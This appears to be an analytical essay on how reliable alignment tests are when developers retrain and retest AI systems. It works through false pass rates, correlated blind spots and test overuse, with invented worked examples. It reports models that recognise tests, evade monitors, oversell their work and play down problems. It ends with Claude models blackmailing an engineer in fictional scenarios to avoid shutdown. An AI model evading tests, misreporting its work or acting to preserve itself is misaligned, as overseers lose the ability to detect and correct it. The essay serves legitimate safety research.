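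If we count each miss as a false pass, the best tool has a false pass rate of 42%. Keeping the other numbers the same, a system that passes would be aligned with probability 19%, not 50%. With ordinary chat alone, the probability would be 13%. On the models that were easiest to audit, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs, which would raise the probability to 43%. These probabilities may be too high, because the investigator knew there was something to find. The benchmark also contains no aligned models, so we can only guess what share of them would pass.

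The misses weren't spread evenly either. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Repeating an audit therefore helps less than you would expect from the average success rate, because it may keep missing the same fault. A different kind of audit may help more. When the investigator could read transcripts from Petri, a tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations, it found the deference in 41 of 64 runs, though it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37.

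Several tests work well together only if they have different blind spots. In the example with two tests, if half of the misaligned systems that pass the first also pass the second, the chance that a system passing both is aligned falls from 90% to 64%. If all of them pass the second, it adds no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment techniques and examines how far seven of them share seven ways of failing.

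AI auditors may share blind spots even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies are about wrong answers to questions, so they don't show that AI auditors would miss the same misaligned systems, but they are a reason not to assume that the auditors' errors are independent.

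Making a single test longer has the same limitation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a naive safety case that starts from even odds that an AI is misaligned and assumes that a misaligned one has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving on each input. After the AI passes about a thousand checks, the chance that it is misaligned is below 1 in 20,000. But an AI that can recognise a test may behave well on all thousand. If even one misaligned system in twenty could do this, the chance that a passing system is misaligned would stay at about 5%, however many checks the developer added.

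Base rates are harder to find than false pass rates. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an attempt to predict them before training. A language model reads descriptions of another model and its proposed training data, then estimates the probability that the training will make that model misbehave more on 200 multiple-choice questions. The increase counts only if it is consistent across the questions and exceeds a threshold set so that at most 5% of harmless training runs would cross it. A developer might use such forecasts to decide which training run to avoid, but one failure on a multiple-choice test is much narrower than misalignment in general.

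### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The example's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. One commenter on MacDermott's post liked the main idea but expected the training ideas to succeed or fail together. The commenter saw a decent chance that alignment is easy and many of the ideas work, and a decent chance that it is hard and almost none do. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only if some ideas work and others don't. But he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy, so testing would still help.

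A different critic gave several reasons to expect correlation between attempts. Successive training runs may look almost identical to an outsider, with a few settings changed. Even ideas that seem very different may come from the same people, or from people who read each other's work, and they depend on the same data and the same incomplete understanding of AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that AI agents doing alignment research may share their weights and training data. It warns that if people misjudge these correlations, their overall assessment of safety could be catastrophically wrong even if no individual result is.

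To see how much this matters, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a base rate of 50%, or hard, with a base rate of 1%. These numbers are also invented, but the real uncertainty about alignment's difficulty is wide. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes a range of difficulty from building a steam engine to running the Apollo programme, and argues that there is still little evidence against the Apollo end.

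Even with a perfect test, the developer's prospects are now much worse. In the two-world model, ten attempts almost always produce an aligned system if alignment is easy, but do so less than 10% of the time if it is hard, so the overall chance is 55%. Someone who treated the attempts as independent, each with the average base rate of 25.5%, would wrongly calculate a 95% chance.

With MacDermott's imperfect test, the earlier failures are also evidence about the system that finally passes. The table again gives original calculations, which assume that attempts are independent once we know whether alignment is easy or hard, and that the developer's methods don't improve.

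| Failures so far | Chance that alignment is easy | Chance that the next system is aligned, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 36% | 67% |
| 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 9% |

Half of all attempts fail the test if alignment is easy, and 89% fail if it is hard. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 1.78 (0.89/0.5). The evidence accumulates because every failure bears on whether alignment is easy or hard. A system that passes has a 90% chance of being aligned if alignment is easy and an 8% chance if it is hard. As failures mount, our estimate of the chance that a passing system is aligned falls from a weighted average of these two figures towards 8%.

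The formula for k failures followed by a pass is:

(0.5^k × 0.45 + 0.892^k × 0.009) ÷ (0.5^k × 0.5 + 0.892^k × 0.108)

The numerator counts aligned systems that pass in the easy and the hard world, and the denominator counts all systems that pass. The terms for the failures cancelled when there was only one base rate, but they no longer do because 0.5 and 0.892 are different.

The failures are evidence about which world the developer is in, but they don't make the final system worse. That world determines the system's chances of being aligned, so an observer who already knew which world it was could ignore the failures. For the same two companies from before, the probability that the system is aligned is now 75% for the one releasing its first system and 8% for the one releasing its twentieth after nineteen failures.

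Starting out more optimistic helps, but only for a while. If we begin 90% confident that alignment is easy, a system that passes on the first attempt has an 88% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 65% if the system passes after five failures, and to 18% if it passes after ten.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, proved a related result for mathematical problems without assuming only two levels of difficulty. In their model, right answers always pass, a fixed share ε of wrong answers also pass, and every success rate from 0% to 100% starts out equally likely. If the first pass comes on attempt N, the chance that it is false rises with N, and their expression for that chance simplifies to Nε/(1 + Nε). If 10% of wrong answers pass, the chance is 9% when the first pass comes on the first attempt, 33% on the fifth, 50% on the tenth and 67% on the twentieth.

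They also checked the prediction by grouping problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then asking human experts to mark a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of the answers wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges found the same trend but missed many of the errors, marking only 24% and 13% wrong in the five-to-eight group. A developer that relied on AI judges might therefore underestimate its false pass rate.

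A model works on thousands of maths problems, and the ones that need many attempts are mostly the hard ones. A developer has only one alignment problem to solve and doesn't know how hard it is. The probabilities work the same way for alignment, but nobody can check them against thousands of cases.

### How much does another run change?

Experiments on small changes to training support the critics' view that attempts tend to fail together. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model on programming problems that it could solve only by cheating, then measured whether it had become misaligned more generally. They repeated each training recipe four or five times. Runs that learned to cheat under the ordinary recipe had misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36. Another recipe first trained the model on documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable, which the researchers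 hoped would stop the misalignment from spreading. Its scores were 0.37 to 0.55.

The two ranges don't overlap, so the choice of recipe mattered more than luck between runs. With a pass mark of 0.3, a developer could get a pass by rerunning the first recipe, but none of the second recipe's runs would have come close. Luck still played some part, because a run that never learned to cheat showed no rise in misalignment.

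*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller change. The researchers varied the learning schedule, which controls how strongly each stage of training alters the model. In their main example, they trained a Qwen model on risky financial data. Changing the schedule made no meaningful difference to the outcome, and the models still became misaligned well beyond finance. A developer that changed only the schedule after each failure would in effect have made about one attempt.

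Rerunning a failed idea can undo most of the benefit of a later pass. Suppose a tenth of the ideas on MacDermott's list always produce an aligned system and the rest never do. A developer tries one idea, fails the test, reruns the same idea and passes. If the test's mistakes on the two systems are independent, the failure and the pass cancel out, and the system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer had instead picked a new idea at random for the second attempt and passed, the chance would have been 50%.

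### When failures are good news

Earlier failures can also make it more likely that the system that passes is aligned. Imagine that the developer has ten ideas and somehow knows that exactly one works. Each failure then makes the remaining ideas more likely to be the one that works. After five ideas have failed the 90% test, each of the other five has an 18% chance of being the right one. If the sixth passes, it has a 66% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the first had passed.

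No developer knows that its list contains a working idea, so a failure both eliminates one idea and casts doubt on the others. Which effect is stronger depends on how similar the ideas are. A developer with ten unrelated approaches has more reason to continue after five failures than one with ten variations on the same approach.

A run of failures may also mean that the test is strict. Suppose we know the base rate of alignment is 10%, but not whether a company uses MacDermott's test or one that passes half as many aligned systems and only a twentieth as many misaligned ones. If we think the two tests are equally likely and the first system passes, it is aligned with probability 59%. If ten systems fail before one passes, that probability rises to 72%, because ten failures in a row are much more common with the strict test, and passing that test is stronger evidence of alignment.

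An outsider who sees only the number of failures therefore can't tell whether to be worried or reassured. The company can learn more by running its test on systems with planted faults, as AuditBench did, and on systems it has good reason to trust. If the trusted systems also fail, the test is strict or inaccurate. If they pass and the new candidates keep failing, the company should suspect its training methods.

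### How many attempts are worth making?

If attempts are independent, the best number is either none or as many as possible. In MacDermott's example, a system that passes is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. A developer that can stop safely should therefore make no attempts if a misaligned release would do more harm than an aligned release would do good. If it would do less harm, the developer should continue until a system passes. The results of earlier attempts give it no reason to change this decision.

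The two-world model gives a more useful answer because each failure makes a system that later passes less likely to be aligned. If a misaligned release is as bad as an aligned one is good, the developer should make at most three attempts. The limit falls to two if a misaligned release is twice as bad, and to one if it is three times as bad. If it is four times as bad, the developer shouldn't start, because even a system that passes on the first attempt has a 25% chance of being misaligned.

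Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern with real programs. They gave a model one point for a correct solution, subtracted points for a wrong one that passed the short tests, and did not penalize extra attempts. With a four-point penalty for a wrong solution, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. In a theoretical version of their analysis with a ten-point penalty, the best limit for almost every model was zero.

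The reason is the same mixture of easy and hard cases. For one small Llama model, the researchers classed 58% of the programming problems as easy. The model solved the easy problems 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time, and the short tests caught three quarters of its wrong solutions. One rejected solution therefore reduces the chance that a problem is easy from 58% to 17%. But the pattern varied between models. A larger Llama model's false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts, while those of the Code Llama models rose much more slowly, and the researchers couldn't find an intuitive reason for the difference.

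In the two-world model, most of the benefit of allowing more attempts comes from the first few. For a developer that would stop if no attempt passed, going from one attempt to five raises the chance of deploying an aligned system from 23% to 45%, and the chance of deploying a misaligned one from 7% to 25%. Going from five to twenty raises the chance of deploying an aligned system by only about three more percentage points, but raises the chance of deploying a misaligned one to 46%. If alignment is easy, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first five attempts passes. Later attempts therefore happen almost entirely in the hard world, where eleven out of twelve passes are false.

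A developer that would deploy its last system even if it fails the tests still benefits from more attempts, but the benefit soon becomes very small. Its chance of deploying a misaligned system falls from about 75% with one attempt to 54% with five, but only to 51% with twenty. To do much better, it has to change its methods or its tests.

The case for stopping early is strongest when the developer doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* argues that strategies that are helpful, or even necessary, if alignment is easy can be catastrophic if it is hard. Continuing to try after repeated failures is one such strategy. After three failures in the two-world model, the chance that alignment is hard has risen from 50% to 85%, and a pass on the fourth attempt is more likely to be false than true. Under Bowman's procedure, developers also change plans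 if their systems keep failing in consistent ways. A developer could decide in advance how many failures it will accept, and make further attempts only if it has found and fixed something that gives it reason to expect a higher base rate.

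## How repeated retraining can make the tests less reliable

The calculations so far assumed that a test catches the same share of misaligned systems on the twentieth attempt as on the first. That is reasonable if the developer throws away each failed system and learns nothing from the result. But in Bowman's loop, the team works out why a system failed, changes the training and runs the same tests again. The changes might remove the misalignment, or they might remove only the signs that the tests detect. The retrained system passes in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the test results which one happened.

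### Resampling and training against the test

MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Both use the same test, which is to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice stands on a street corner and asks passers-by to translate it, and the first person who succeeds turns out to speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize. The first person to read it gets the translation from ChatGPT if necessary and collects the money. Bob's winner is therefore no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

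Alice is resampling. Bob's method is like training against the test, because the incentive to pass influences people before they take it. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails his test is very similar to another misaligned model that passes. A small change during training can then make a detectable fault undetectable. He therefore expects training against the test to leave the developer with the base rate of 10% instead of 50%.

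Repairing a system after a failed test falls between Alice's method and Bob's. MacDermott concedes that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than choosing at random. He still thinks repair is closer to Alice's method, because it involves a lot of trying things until something works.

Even a little of Bob's method can make the test much less reliable if the effects accumulate. Suppose each repair makes the test slightly easier for misaligned systems to pass, so that the false pass rate starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points after every failure, while MacDermott's other numbers stay the same. A system that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 25% on the third attempt and 17% on the fifth. By the ninth attempt, aligned and misaligned systems are equally likely to pass, so the test can't help distinguish them.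 The rate of increase is invented, and a developer who repairs the real fault each time might see no increase.

### When training on a test pays

According to a reply to MacDermott's post, training on a test can make a passing system more likely to be aligned, even if it makes the test less reliable. The odds that a passing system is aligned are the base odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the base odds by making aligned systems more common. A passing system is more likely to be aligned if the base odds rise by a larger factor than the likelihood ratio falls.

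With resampling, MacDermott's numbers give even odds (1/9 × 9) that a passing system is aligned. If training on the test raises the base rate from 10% to 60% and lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 2, the odds become 1.5 × 2, or 3 to 1, so a passing system has a 75% chance of being aligned. If the base rate rises only to 20% and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, the odds are 0.25 × 1.2, and the chance is 23%. If training makes the test useless, the base rate has to exceed 50% for the developer to do better than with resampling.

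The reply raises the possibility that the base rate could rise if a test works better early in training than at the end. In its example, the test simply asks a model whether it is aligned. The developer asks models while they are still weak and discards those that answer no. The developer then makes the remaining model more capable, using training that is easier for honest models than for dishonest ones. By the end, even a misaligned model would be clever enough to answer yes, so the final test has almost no value. But the model might still be more likely to be aligned if its early values persisted.

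It also disputes how much can be concluded from the similarity between models that fail and models that pass. A small reward for passing may change little if the rest of the training strongly favours models that fail the test.

Developers have more reason to train on a test when they can discard only a few training runs. A company that can discard a hundred can keep its test out of training and wait for a system to pass. If a company can do only one run, it may have to deploy the resulting system, so it gains more from raising the chance that the system is aligned than from keeping the test accurate.

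The pass rate may rise whether or not the training helped, so the developer can't use the test to find out. In some experiments, models trained against a monitor learned to pass it while still misbehaving, although *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also describes results in which strong or varied monitors seemed to prevent this.

### Problems that developers stop seeing

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that if this works for AI alignment, people will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail. It could fail if developers stop seeing what goes wrong.

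Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The developers may fix some bugs, but they can also stop the software from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors while customers have the same trouble as before. Over time the software probably gets worse, because nobody sees the new problems.

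He thinks one of the likelier routes to disaster is that a company building AGI will notice some problems in advance and train until it no longer sees them, without dealing with their causes. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the outputs they like more common, already encourages this. People systematically overlook some kinds of mistakes, so the training favours those mistakes. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful.

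Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations create such incentives all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replies that these organisations hide problems at every level, and that the public often finds out only after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived because wiping it out was hard with twentieth-century technology.

Even according to this reply, hidden problems are usually survivable and are fatal only in a critical attempt. The argument therefore relies on Yudkowsky's premise that such an attempt is coming. Wentworth adds that a company's record might look reassuring just before that attempt, because it would include a long list of faults that the company had found and apparently fixed.

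Evidence from current models supports both sides. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* judges leading models to be helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts, and notes that developers trained them partly on whether their outputs looked good to a judge. But it also cites faults listed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, including overselling incomplete work, playing down problems and making failures less obvious. Wentworth's argument predicts faults of this kind. However, people noticed them, so developers can still try to correct them.

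A test can miss some problems even when developers rarely use it. Wentworth's example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly, but only a large test lasting decades would have revealed that it harmed people. If an alignment test has a gap like this, the twentieth system is no more likely than the first to exploit it, but the developer won't discover the gap no matter how many systems fail the test.

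### How many loops can the tests withstand?

Bowman accepts that his procedure can select for systems that evade its tests, and he writes that developers should worry about this if a system passes only after many rounds of retraining. He thinks a company with excellent versions of all the tests he proposes could plausibly retrain and retest thousands of times without seriously weakening them. With only two or three tests and some bad luck, he says, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure. He admits that the number of safe rounds depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with, which makes any numerical estimate uncertain.

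A simple calculation gives some support to both claims. Suppose that no attempt ever produces an aligned system, that each test passes 30% of misaligned systems, and that the tests err independently. A misaligned system then passes all six tests with probability 0.3^6, or about 0.07%. The chance of at least one false pass is 0.4% in five loops and 52% in 1,000. With only two tests, 9% of misaligned systems pass both, and the chance of at least one false pass is 38% in five loops.

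Six tests of this quality therefore wouldn't reliably catch misaligned systems over thousands of loops. If each test passed only 10% of misaligned systems, the risk that one would pass all six within 1,000 loops would fall to 0.1%, which is much closer to what Bowman describes. If each passed 42%, the miss rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a false pass within 1,000 loops would be almost certain.

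These figures assume that the tests don't share blind spots. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* shows how much this assumption can matter, using an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, because nine of them then add no protection.

Real AI-run checks fall between these extremes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two responses is better. Their main set had ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the researchers estimate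 the equivalent number of independent judges as:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

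The table shows how correlations of this size would affect six tests that each pass 30% of misaligned systems. The figures are original calculations using a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) in which some misaligned systems are harder to catch than others. The third column again assumes that no attempt is aligned. The last column assumes a base rate of 10% and that 53% of aligned systems pass all six tests, as would happen if each test independently passed 90% of them.

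| Correlation between the tests' misses | Misaligned systems that pass all six | Loops until a false pass is more likely than not | Chance that a passing system is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 951 | 99% |
| 0.21 | 2.1% | 34 | 74% |
| 0.56 | 11% | 6 | 34% |
| 1 | 30% | 2 | 16% |

Even the modest correlation found among the small models reduces the safe number of loops from hundreds to dozens. With the correlation found among the stronger models, six tests catch slightly fewer misaligned systems than two independent tests, which 9% of misaligned systems pass. Hossain and colleagues studied mistaken preferences between responses, so the errors of misalignment tests might be more or less correlated than these. But a developer that relies on six tests to survive a thousand loops needs evidence that each test works and that the tests have different blind spots.

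Using different companies' models as judges may not make the judges much more independent. On the benchmark where the strongest judges did best, those from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. Changing the style of the prompt made no difference on average. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the average correlation between a strong judge and a weak one was only 0.07. However, independence is less useful if many of the judges are poor. The three strongest judges still reached the right majority decision slightly more often than a mixed group of eleven, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

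In the top row of the table, a tenth of attempts produce an aligned system and the tests are independent. A system then passes after about nineteen attempts on average, and it is almost certainly aligned. A developer would need Bowman's "thousands" of loops only if aligned systems were extremely rare or the tests rejected nearly all of them. The developer would have good reason to change its methods long before then.

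### Held-out data and what each failure reveals

Machine learning researchers have a similar problem with test data. They normally train a model on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on a separate "holdout" set. If they use the holdout results to decide what to try next, the final model may do better on those examples than on new ones.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show how reusing a holdout set can inflate test scores. They generated 10,000 variables for each example and assigned its label by chance, so no method could predict labels in new data with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training and holdout sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst never trained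 on the holdout set in the usual sense, but using it to choose variables fitted the classifier to some of that set's accidental patterns.

The researchers' remedy, called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and the program compares it with the result from the holdout data. If the two roughly agree, the program confirms the result and reveals almost nothing else. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and counts the disagreement toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the program stops answering. The analyst can therefore run an enormous number of successful checks but only a limited number of failed ones. By analogy, a developer with nineteen failures has used up more of its test than one with nineteen passes.

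Another result in the paper shows that the amount of detail in the test results matters too. Suppose a system that the developer chose without seeing any test results would wrongly pass with probability β, because the test questions happened to suit it. If the developer instead chooses the system in response to earlier results, and could have seen H different histories of those results, the probability of a wrong pass is at most H × β.

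If a developer stops at the first pass and learns only that its earlier systems failed, as in MacDermott's resampling, there is only one possible history before each attempt. H is therefore 1, and the test is as good on the twentieth attempt as on the first. If each failure instead comes with one of eight possible diagnoses, there are 8^6, or about 262,000, possible histories after six failures. If β is one in a million, the upper limit on the risk for the seventh system is 26%, and after one more failure there is no guarantee. The real risk may be far below this limit, because developers aren't trying to exploit the test.

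Developers need to know why a system failed a test so they can repair the fault instead of guessing, but the more they learn about why it failed, the more closely the next system may fit the test. One way to avoid this is to use one set of tests to investigate failures and another to decide on release.

### Why image classifiers fared well

Researchers found that reusing the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks did much less damage than it could in theory. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. By then, others had been tuning models on the old sets for almost a decade.

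Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11–14% on the new ImageNet test, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each percentage point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The newer models should have lost most of their advantage if years of tuning had made them good only at the old tests. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that reuse of the old tests was an unlikely cause of the drop.

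*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses several explanations for why reusing test sets did so little harm. One is that researchers mostly checked whether a new model beat the previous best and ignored those that didn't, which limited how much they learned from the test. The paper's own explanation is that the models were similar to one another. If the same holds for alignment, a developer's tests may stay reliable for longer when it makes only small changes between attempts. But when one of these similar attempts fails, the others tend to fail too, so they are less likely to produce an aligned system.

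The image results are more reassuring for choosing between candidates than for deciding whether to release one. The best ImageNet model still ranked near the top on the new images, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Even if a ranking holds on new tests, a developer can't rely on it to judge whether a system is safe enough, because the best candidate may still be misaligned.

### When the system can recognise the test

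Some current AI models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, whereas an image classifier doesn't behave differently because a picture comes from a test set. This difference weakens the comparison considerably. Dwork and colleagues assume that the holdout examples come from the same source as the cases the developer cares about. If a system can distinguish tests from real use and acts accordingly, good test results may be poor evidence of how it will behave in real use.

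Recht and colleagues separate the harm done by reusing a test from the harm done by differences between the test and new data. Writing fresh questions solves the first problem, but not the second if the new questions still look like a test. They also found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original image sets, even though nothing was deliberately exploiting the differences. Making a staged scenario indistinguishable from real use is probably harder.

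Resampling also has this problem, because discarding the systems that misbehave openly leaves the ones that hide it. If one misaligned system in twenty recognises all six tests, and the rest pass as often as in the top row of the table, 99% of the misaligned systems that pass will be ones that recognise the tests. Retraining could make this worse by teaching a system to recognise them.

Bowman lists findings that should make a developer doubt its tests instead of just retraining the model. One is evidence from a model's internal workings that it is reasoning carefully about how to evade several tests. Another is a model that clearly misbehaves in a staged scenario while the tools for inspecting its internals show nothing wrong. He also recommends having researchers who know all the tests build a misaligned model designed to pass them. If they succeed, the tests are inadequate, but failure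 is only weak evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

The most direct protection is to keep some tests out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some tests in training and saving others, with different blind spots, for the final evaluation. It gives an example from interpretability researcher Neel Nanda involving a probe, a small detector for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. A developer could train the model against one fixed probe, then build a new one for the final check. Nanda is more worried about rebuilding the probe every hundred steps during training, since this might train the model to evade detection by probes in general.

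Bowman says that the more rounds of testing and retraining a developer needs, the more desirable it is to find new tests to add late in the process. Once a reserved test catches a failure and the developer studies it and retrains the system in response, that test has become part of the retraining process, and the developer needs a new one for the next attempt.

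## What developers learn from repairing failed models

A developer that studies a failure uses up part of its test, but it may find out what went wrong, which can make its next attempt more likely to produce an aligned system. The developer MacDermott describes never gets this benefit because it picks each new idea at random.

### How much a repair can add

In his essay for Anthropic, Bowman recommends treating the cause of the misalignment "rather than simply masking the first symptoms". In easy cases, developers might redesign the reward for one training task or remove a batch of badly labelled data. In harder cases, they might trace which training data contributed most to the behaviour, or run a small experiment to check their explanation. Bowman also cites a trial audit, under fairly favourable conditions, in which auditors used several independent methods to find facts about a model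 that ordinary behavioural tests wouldn't readily show. One method was to prompt the model to speak as someone other than an assistant.

Suppose the odds that the next system is aligned start at MacDermott's 1 to 9 and double with each repair, while the test's likelihood ratio stays at 9. After k repairs, the odds are 2^k to 9 before the test and 2^k to 1 after a pass.

| Repairs so far | Chance that the next system is aligned, before testing | Chance that it is aligned, if it passes |
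|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 67% |
| 2 | 31% | 80% |
| 3 | 47% | 89% |
| 5 | 78% | 97% |

If repairs work this well, a system that passes after five failures is much safer than one that passes on the first attempt. But this result depends heavily on the doubling, which is an invented figure. If each repair raised the odds by only a tenth, five repairs would lift the base rate from 10% to 15%, and a system that then passed would have a 62% chance of being aligned.

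A repair that removes only the symptom leaves the odds at 1 to 9, a 10% chance. If the repair also makes the test useless, passing it doesn't raise that chance, whether the developer has made one repair or five.

The developer needs a new test to tell the two kinds of repair apart. Suppose a repair is equally likely to have aligned the system or to have taught a misaligned system to pass the old test every time. If an aligned system passes the old test 90% of the time, a pass leaves a 47% chance that the system is aligned, slightly below the 50% chance before the test. If the system instead passes a new test that has MacDermott's error rates and that the repair didn't affect, the chance rises to 90%.

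Repairs also have to offset the evidence from each failure that alignment is hard. In the two-world model, where alignment may be easy or hard, the first failure lowers the average base rate from 25.5% to 18.6%. The repair that follows has to multiply the odds by 1.5 just to bring the rate back to 25.5%.

### Test, analyse and fix

Engineers have long had ways to measure whether repairs make a machine more reliable. The US Department of Defense calls its procedure "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers test a system, trace each failure to its root cause and change the design. They then retest to check that the fault is gone and that the change hasn't introduced another.

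A National Academies panel reviewed the mathematical models that the department uses to track this process, known as reliability growth models. They go back to 1964, when J. T. Duane studied test records for aircraft accessories. He found that cumulative failures and test time formed a roughly straight line when he plotted both on logarithmic scales. In symbols:

N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, and λ sets the scale. The failure rate at time t is λβt^(β − 1). If β is below 1, failures become rarer as testing continues, so the system is improving. If β is 1, the rate is constant, and if β is above 1, the system is getting worse. In 1974 Crow turned this pattern into a full statistical model. The Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it, and engineers now often call it the AMSAA-Crow model.

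With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, engineers should expect ten failures in the first 100 hours and ten more in the next 300. The failure rate halves between hour 100 and hour 400, from one every 20 hours to one every 40.

Progress is usually slow. NIST's *Duane plots*, a page in an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a rule of thumb equivalent to a β between 0.4 and 0.7 for virtually all test programmes. Halving the failure rate takes about three times as much total test time at 0.4, which is close to the best that engineers achieve, and about ten times as much at 0.7. NIST associates values near 0.7 with inexperienced teams and with systems whose failure mechanisms engineers don't understand well, which is a fair description of alignment.

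The timing of the failures matters as well as their number. In NIST's worked example, a system failed eight times in 1,500 hours, at hours 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499. That averages one failure every 188 hours, but the fitted model estimates one every 333 hours by the end of the test, because the early failures were much closer together. Eight evenly spaced failures would have shown no improvement. In NIST's *NHPP power law*, another page of the handbook, the failure rate stays at its last value once engineers stop changing the system.

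All this assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. The panel imagines engineers who test a system at low temperatures, fix the faults they find, and then test it at high temperatures. The system may fail more often in the second test, even though it has fewer faults. Planners allow for such gaps. In a typical planning curve, they aim for 90 hours between failures at the end of development, expect 81 in operational tests, and require only 65. AI developers have no comparable figure for the gap between an alignment test and real use.

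Another limitation is that testing tends to find common faults before rare ones. A fault that appears once in 10,000 hours has a 14% chance of appearing in a 1,500-hour test. If a company then runs 1,000 copies of the system at once, the fault will appear about every ten hours. The panel warned that projections which ignore undiscovered faults are too optimistic. It opposed using the models for forecasts without thorough validation, and expected validation to show that they can't predict reliability beyond the very near future.

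### Blackmail and its repair

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but in 2025 Anthropic tested the models as agents that could use tools. In fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause and tried several repairs.

The developers considered three explanations for the behaviour: the safety training had accidentally rewarded it, some other part of the training had caused it as a side effect, or the safety training had not covered such situations. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. In situations the safety training didn't cover, the model seemed to fall back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario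 gave the AI a different name, which fits this explanation. Further reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour, which counts against the other two.

The team first tried to repair the model by training it on about 10,000 transcripts they had generated of scenarios much like the test, in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misalignment on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also gave ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on a larger set of such transcripts cut it to about 1%.

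This kind of training didn't reduce misalignment on automated audits that the team had kept out of training. The team calls such repairs risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

The team got better results from a less obvious repair, which was to train the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This training was quite unlike the test, because the assistant had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. It achieved the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader alignment assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misalignment rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

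Two released models show the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Other differences between the models may explain part of this, but the contrast is consistent with another Anthropic experiment. In that experiment, after a preparatory stage of training, training on simple one-turn conversations improved a model's behaviour as a company email agent that discovers it may be replaced.

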